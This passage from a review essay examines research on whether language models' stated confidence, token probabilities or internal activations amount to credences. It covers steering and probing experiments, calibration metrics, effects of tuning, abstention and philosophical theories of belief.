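Kumaran and colleagues found in their main experiments that Gemma had formed a confidence before the prompt explicitly asked for one. They conclude that models compute confidence automatically while answering, but these experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because Gemma was reading a finished answer. The prompt also began by saying that it would show a question and an answer Gemma had given before, which might have encouraged Gemma to evaluate the answer. Models may therefore not form a confidence every time they answer a question.

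### More than the token probability, but no more accurate

The activations at the token just before the answer determine the probability of the answer's first token. If stated confidence were simply a readout of that probability, changing these activations should change the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried steering, patching and averaging at this position, and none affected stated confidence. Steering the activations at the answer's first token, which determine the probability of the second, also had no effect.

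They then tested how well token probabilities predict stated confidence. They summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: the mean, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. Elsewhere they put the total for these activations at about 75% and don't explain the difference, but both figures are far above 10%. For comparison, the confidence Gemma stated when it first answered explained 40% of the variance in its later statements about the same answers.

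The test favors the activations because a probe can use whichever of their thousands of values best predict stated confidence. The six measures also describe only the wording that Gemma produced, so they leave out the probability of paraphrases and most information about other answers. Stated confidence could therefore still depend on the wider distribution of possible answers, even though it is not a simple readout of the answer's token probability.

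Stated confidence draws on more information than token probability does, but it was no better at identifying right answers. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. Some of the additional information may have little to do with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues note that second-order confidence can be biased, for example when people become more confident in an option because they chose it. A useful next test would be to combine the two signals. If the combination ranked answers better than log-probability alone, stated confidence would contain information about correctness that token probability lacks.

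### Signals of accuracy that stated confidence doesn't use

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked whether models have information about their accuracy that they do not express. They studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, using three prompts: one for only an answer, one for only the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, and one for both.

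Miao and Ungar found a direction in the activations of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B that tracked how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A different direction predicted the confidence the model stated. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. They conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but does not use this when stating a confidence.

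Two signals in a network can rise and fall together across questions even if they lie along perpendicular directions, so the geometry alone doesn't show that they vary independently. For example, the axes on a chart of height against weight are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to weigh more.

Their correction method gives better evidence. A probe first estimated the model's accuracy on each question, and steering then moved the stated confidence toward that estimate. For Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that was missing from the model's original stated confidence. However, the probe was trained on questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

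The relation between the two signals also depended on the prompt. With another method of finding the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only had to state its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this a "reasoning contamination effect". However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, so it must have come from how the model processed the request to do both.

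In these experiments the model predicted its success without seeing an answer, whereas Gemma judged an answer already in the prompt. A model could do one of these well and the other badly.

### Components that raise the stated number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They tested two tuned models with 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model answered a question and then gave its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones. They focused on cases where this sharply *lowered* the model's confidence, and searched for the components responsible for the difference.

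The most important connections were a small set, mainly in the middle-to-late layers, and were largely the same across three question sets. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap between its scores for high and low numbers.

These components did not respond to whether the answer was right. In one example, Qwen answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong "priest" and the absurd "board game". Averaged over many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the gap by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components express confidence in whatever the model said, true or not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that models are more confident in answers presented as their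 own.

But their choice of cases limits this conclusion. They selected questions on which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, so these were already cases where the model failed to recognize the right answer. When they ran the same search on cases where the correct answer *raised* confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. Other parts of the network may therefore respond to correctness when the model can recognize the right answer.

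Zhao and colleagues steered the ten most important components to reduce overconfidence. At the best of several steering strengths, ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvements on MMLU were smaller, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength with the lowest ECE (0.020) had a worse Brier score (0.161) than slightly weaker steering, which had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. This suggests that the stronger steering made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary correction of the output, fitted to questions with known answers, reached an ECE of 0.008. Steering is therefore more useful as evidence that these components cause high stated confidence than as a way to calibrate it.

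### What did tuning change?

Kumaran et al. and Zhao et al. tested only tuned models, so their results can't show what RLHF changed. In comparisons of what base and tuned models write, tuning usually raised stated confidence, but these comparisons don't identify the internal cause. Tuning might strengthen the components that favor high numbers, weaken the influence of accuracy signals, or create a new assessment. Zhao et al. suggest the first possibility and leave comparing models at different training stages to future work.

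Miao and Ungar tested whether the internal direction for stated confidence remains after tuning. They found the direction in each base model and used it to steer the tuned version. The table shows the average stated confidence.

| Tuned model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

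Miao and Ungar infer that tuning doesn't eliminate the confidence signal and that tuned models may fail to express it faithfully. The table supports the first claim in that the same direction still controls the stated number. But they found the direction by giving the base models notes on how confident to sound. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to state a high or low number, rather than a judgment about whether the model is right. A tuned model would also need to represent such an instruction.

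A direct comparison before and after training exists for a different kind of reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' RLCR to train a model to state its confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Guo and colleagues then converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the digits of the stated confidence. Before training, the final layers favored high digits for right and wrong answers alike. Afterward, they favored low digits for many wrong answers, while the model's activations remained broadly similar. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. Running the same analysis before and after preference training would show whether RLHF weakens such a signal or only raises the stated confidence.

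### Does confidence affect whether a model answers?

If stated confidence reflects a separate assessment, that assessment might also influence other behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all tuned models, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

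1. The models chose an answer, with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the option's token probability, corrected it with temperature scaling, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations to see whether it would abstain more or less often.
4. The models had to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%.

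In the first phase, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the uncorrected token probabilities. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions, reduced the ECE of stated confidence to at most 0.032. But its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability, so stated confidence wasn't very informative here despite its low ECE after correction.

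When GPT-4o could abstain, it did so on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. The table shows how well the two signals from the first phase predicted abstention in the second. The values are pseudo-R², which is 0 for a regression that predicts no better than the average abstention rate and higher for better predictions. All the regressions also control for the question's difficulty, its content and how easily related Wikipedia text could be found.

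| Model | Controls only | Plus token probability | Plus stated confidence | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Each signal improved the prediction even when the regression already included the other. For Gemma and Qwen, stated confidence was the better single predictor, although it was worse at identifying right answers. This result and the modest correlation between the two signals (0.32 to 0.43) are further evidence that stated confidence isn't just a noisy copy of the token probability.

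Both signals also predicted abstention when the models had a threshold to follow, though stated confidence added very little for DeepSeek. The models didn't apply the thresholds literally. At a corrected token probability of 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

Steering greatly changed Gemma's abstention rate, from 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest toward high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. However, they made the steering direction by comparing questions where the best answer's token probability was far above the abstention option's with questions where the two were closer. The direction may therefore partly encode the choice to abstain, in which case adding it would change the abstention rate even if confidence did not drive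 abstention.

The steering direction also came from token probabilities, not from stated confidence, so there is only correlational evidence that the assessment behind stated confidence influences abstention. General caution about certain questions could produce both low stated confidence and abstention, without either causing the other.

Probes of Gemma's activations just before its answer in the first phase explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in corrected token probability. In the TriviaQA experiments, the activations before the answer explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence. The multiple-choice format may account for the difference, because the prompt listed every possible answer and Gemma could begin evaluating them before it answered.

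The same activations predicted abstention better than the two confidence signals together, so they contained relevant information that neither signal captured. This information doesn't seem to have been knowledge of which answers were right. A probe trained to predict correctness from these activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and whatever it detected beyond the two signals predicted abstention no better than chance.

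## Does better calibration make stated confidence the model's credence?

The case for taking a tuned model's stated confidence as the guide to what it takes to be true has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After tuning, an answer's token probability follows the reward for giving that answer.
2. A credence should follow the evidence for a claim.
3. A tuned model's stated confidence matches its accuracy better than its token probabilities do.
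4. Its stated confidence is therefore the better guide to its credence.

The first premise is only partly true. After tuning, a token probability still depends partly on what the starting model learned from text, and it can reflect evidence as well as reward. If only right answers earn reward, better-supported answers earn more reward on average. Reward can also distort stated confidence.

The second premise describes what a credence ought to do. A juror who ignores an alibi still has a high, though badly supported, credence that the defendant is guilty. A signal that responds poorly to evidence could therefore still be a credence, although responding well counts in favor of its being one. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested language models using Bayesian epistemology and found that their confidence was high when the prompt contained evidence that fit the question and low when the evidence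 was irrelevant.

The third premise is about accuracy, but a credence can be well supported by the evidence and still be inaccurate. Suppose most of the texts a model learned from give the same wrong date for a battle. A credence of 0.95 in that date would be well supported, but it would count as overconfidence in a calibration test. The premise also isn't true in general. It holds for GPT-4 on TriviaQA if we measure calibration by ECE, but not for the small open models that Proskurina and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions.

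Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that the better calibrated of two signals is closer to the model's credence.

### Accurate numbers that aren't beliefs

The assumption fails if a model merely imitates a calibrated person, which Lin and colleagues warned could happen. Someone who reads out a weather service's forecasts will be well calibrated about rain without having thought about the weather.

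Imitation of people can't easily explain GPT-3's stated confidence on arithmetic problems, because its mistakes differed from theirs. But GPT-3 could have relied on information about which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong, without assessing the particular answer.

Recalibration can turn any score that ranks answers fairly well into accurate probabilities, but a resulting probability of 0.7 may not correspond to anything in the model. For example, the score could be the length of the question, if longer questions are harder.

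A signal doesn't have to be calibrated to represent a model's credence, either. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs "in good faith". If a tuned model's beliefs were overconfident, an overconfident signal would represent them better than a calibrated one.

### What Keeling and Street mean by a credence

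There are two main theories of what a credence is. On the *behaviorist* view, common in economics, it is a number that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. On the *mentalist* view, it is a real mental state that, together with how much the agent values each outcome, causes those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers say that confidence gives insight into how a model works, which a number derived from its choices would not do. The researchers also base their attributions on the model's stated confidence and how often it repeats an answer, rather than on a consistent pattern of choices.

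On the mentalist view, whether a model has credences depends on causes inside the model. One argument that models have credences is that credences best explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated place using text commands. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might explain this equally well. Researchers can also predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but this doesn't show that the model has credences, because the activations could represent something like a desire that correlates with truth.

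Keeling and Street then ask whether the usual measurements would detect credences if models had them. They object to measuring credence by stated confidence because the model samples its reply, so any one report depends partly on chance. The model might output 95% one time and 80% the next.

Asking a model the same question many times can show how much chance affects its stated confidence. If it says 95% most often in 100 trials, and nearly all its other answers are between 93% and 97%, chance has little influence. Keeling and Street accept that the distribution of answers may be informative, but it also depends on the user's settings. A low sampling temperature makes almost any model look consistent. They suggest sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training.

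The suggestion to sample repeatedly works better for base models. Sampling a tuned model at a temperature of 1 reproduces its policy, including any sharpening caused by reward. Repetition also removes only random error, so a model that gives 95% confidence for every answer will still do so in all 100 trials. More fundamentally, Keeling and Street worry that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the distribution of reports reliably reflect the model's credences.

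### From the probability of "Yes" to a credence

Token probabilities have a different problem, because they apply to words and credences apply to propositions. To get from one to the other, we need what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose someone asks a model whether George Washington was the first US president, and it gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply (the numbers are invented):

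| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "yes", "sure" or "absolutely" | 0.12 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.08 |
| "probably" | 0.15 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0.05 |

The *simple* principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60. It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim just as well.

The *additive* principle includes these equivalents and gives 0.72. But the same method gives a credence of 0.08 that Washington was *not* the first president, so the two credences add up to 0.80 when they should add up to 1.

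The *normalized* principle makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1 by dividing each by their total, which gives 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. Leaving out unrelated tokens is reasonable, but the principle also excludes "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim. Including it would mean combining two scales, since 0.15 is the probability of writing the word and the word expresses a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them.

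Rewording the question can change all these probabilities, so a successful principle would also have to specify which wording counts. Lettered options, as in P(True), largely remove the problems with synonyms, hedges and unrelated tokens, but not the dependence on wording.

These failures apply to base models too. A base model's probability for "Yes" is an estimate of how likely "Yes" is to come next, and the most likely text need not be true. In text that looks like a conspiracy forum, an excellent predictor should give high probability to false claims. Base models can be well calibrated on exam questions because the right answer usually follows the question in such texts. Their calibration there reflects accurate text prediction, and treating their probabilities as credence in the answers requires a bridge principle, as it does for a tuned model.

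### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would look inside the network instead. With people, a researcher can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, or pay for forecasts using a proper scoring rule. A language model can't receive the money, and there is little reason to think it would want it. (Developers can use a scoring rule as a training reward, but the training may change the credence they want to measure.)

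They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence:* it roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity:* the same method of reading it works across subjects.
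- *Use:* the model uses it, as it would a belief, in working out what to write.

The accuracy requirement partly supports the third premise. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, which would fit the second premise better. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs better explain a model's success.

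But accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence has the same weakness, because "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as coherent as "this is true".

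Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their requirements for internal representations, but we can also apply them to stated confidence. Better calibration bears mainly on accuracy, so stated confidence would still have to meet the other three requirements.

### Do stated probabilities obey the axioms?

Incoherent probabilities can cost money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. If it buys a bet on each for $0.60 and $0.50, and the winning bet pays $1, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

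In early tests, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) used several ways of measuring uncertainty and reached a similarly negative conclusion.

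The best models of 2026 do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. A typical question gives reports from a news source along with its track record, which suggests whether the source is careful or careless. Suppose a model's stated probability that the source is careful is 0.6, and its stated probability that a claim is true is 0.8 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. If it answers 0.70 when asked directly, the gap is about 0.27 in log-odds.

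Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The table gives the average gap and the average distance between the direct answer and the true probability, both in log-odds.

| Model | Incoherence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
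| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 average less than 2 percentage points. Rewording the questions showed that some of the incoherence in other models was noise. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, whereas Gemini's often stayed in the same direction. GPT's error was about four times its incoherence, so a model's probabilities can be consistent with each other but still inaccurate.

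These results show that the strongest models can state coherent probabilities, but the evidence was in the prompt, and some of the questions were just calculations. When the prompt gave every number and the evidence was synthetic, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On questions that described the evidence in words and linked several claims, Gemini and Haiku had gaps of 0.64 and 0.80. Filbry and colleagues similarly found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating on new evidence, but did much better when they could reason and run code. A model can therefore become coherent by doing the arithmetic, so we can't infer from its coherence whether it has a credence about a fact it learned in training.

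### Do they fit the model's choices?

On either theory of credence, a model's credences should help explain what it does. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven tuned models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet on the outcomes. The models often bet against the side their probabilities favored. Their bets matched that side at most 79% of the time, whether the researchers used stated confidence or token probabilities, and good calibration didn't guarantee that a model's bets would match its probabilities.

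The mismatch may come partly from the prompt, which gave the market's odds and stressed that the market was fair. A forecaster who believes that should move toward the market's probability, and might then have no reason to prefer either side. The bet would reflect this updated belief rather than the one Pal and colleagues measured beforehand.

Yamin and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. If the stated probability were the credence behind the model's decisions, knowing the decisions as well wouldn't help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30% risk of heart disease, but diagnoses it more often in those who have it. Its decisions must then draw on information that the 30% leaves out.

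One study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. The stated probability left out some relevant information in all 16 combinations of model setting and task. Adding the decision as a predictor alongside the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix the problem. This is direct evidence that making a stated probability more accurate need not bring it closer to the belief behind a decision.

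Still, in 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as stated risk rose, and they clearly violated this pattern in only one.

A credence should also stay the same when only the consequences of a mistake change. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compared probabilities stated with and without a description of those consequences, and chose the ones stated without it as the better measure of the belief behind a model's decisions.

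### The case for stated confidence

The best evidence for treating stated confidence as the model's credence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict outputs they had held back.

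For the most capable models, better calibration could make stated confidence the model's credence. Predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the method to two subjects and tested it on a third, which is some evidence of uniformity across subjects. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models gave less informative probabilities, and their choices depended more on whether the prompt described a decision as a bet or in terms of costs.

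*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behavior is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. An interpretationist can therefore accept stated confidence as a good measure of credence in the strongest models without finding any particular internal structure.

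A mentalist will want to know what causes the agreement. The cases also put most of the evidence in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to the factual recall that most calibration studies test. The support for treating stated confidence as credence comes from how well it predicts behavior, which is a different argument from the one about calibration.

### The case for the base model

Reward has not distorted a base model's probabilities. They are also conditional on the preceding text, much as a rational credence is conditional on the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) tested pre-trained-only models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities on evidence more consistently with Bayes’ theorem. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) argues from experiments with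 models trained on synthetic texts that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally.

It is hard to say whose credence this would be. A base model can give the same claim different probabilities when continuing a passage by an astronomer and one by an astrologer, and both can be correct predictions of how the passages continue. Even if a single view of the world underlies both predictions, it belongs to the model before tuning, and tuning may have changed what the model takes to be true as well as what it outputs.

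### The case for corrected token probabilities

If tuning mainly sharpens the probabilities, rescaling them might recover the model's credence. The strongest support comes from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, in which four tuned models answered multiple-choice questions without long reasoning. After temperature scaling, their option probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers and 0.53 to 0.65 for stated phrases.

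Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that the corrected token probabilities could account for. The remainder was almost useless for identifying right answers, but it still predicted whether the model would later stick with its answer.

We expect a credence to track the truth and to guide choices. The corrected token probabilities tracked the truth better, but stated confidence was more closely tied to a later choice. Choosing to stand behind an answer depends on caution as well as belief, though, so the closer tie doesn't show that stated confidence is the purer measure of credence.

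Someone has to fit the temperature using known answers, so calling a corrected 0.7 the model's credence assumes that its real credences are calibrated. The correction also can't undo any changes that training on reward has made to the ranking.

Some researchers call token probabilities beliefs even when the probabilities don't concern a factual claim. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses "model belief" for the probabilities of a model's choices, such as which product it would buy, and found that the model's own estimates of these probabilities were quite different from the actual values. A 70% chance of choosing a product describes how the model is disposed to choose, which doesn't require it to be 70% sure of anything.

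### The case for internal states

A model might have a credence that influences both its stated confidence and its token probabilities but matches neither. This possibility fits the mentalist view best, because a state inside the network can cause a model's answer, its stated confidence and its decision to abstain. Steering experiments have already changed stated confidence and abstention by altering activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, a "thought logging" system that would record as many of an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as possible over time.

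Current methods fall short of the standards, especially uniformity, set by Herrmann and Levinstein, who cite experiments in which the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. Miao and Ungar also found one direction for a model's accuracy and another for its stated confidence, and it isn't obvious that either is the model's credence. Choosing the more accurate direction just because it is more accurate would repeat the mistake of treating accuracy as proof of belief.

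### The case for no credence at all

Perhaps nothing in a language model plays the role of a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this possibility and say that attributing beliefs to models would then be much less helpful. On Keeling and Street's view, every claim about a model's credence would in that case be false, however well calibrated the model's stated confidence.

Token probability, stated confidence and choices disagree, which is the best reason to take seriously the possibility that a model has no single degree of belief. Each signal may be responding to different features of the prompt. Similarly, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* found that when models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, the target shifted during the game. However, failing to maintain an unwritten choice is different from lacking a view about who was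 the first president.

People's reports and choices are inconsistent too, so a model could have credences even if its reports and choices sometimes disagree. Smolin and Wilder's results also make it harder to argue that the strongest models have no credences, at least on the interpretationist view. But they complicate the idea that each model has one credence per question. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had written. A model's credence, if it has one, may be partly specific to a particular conversation, and it may not be fixed before the model starts to reason.
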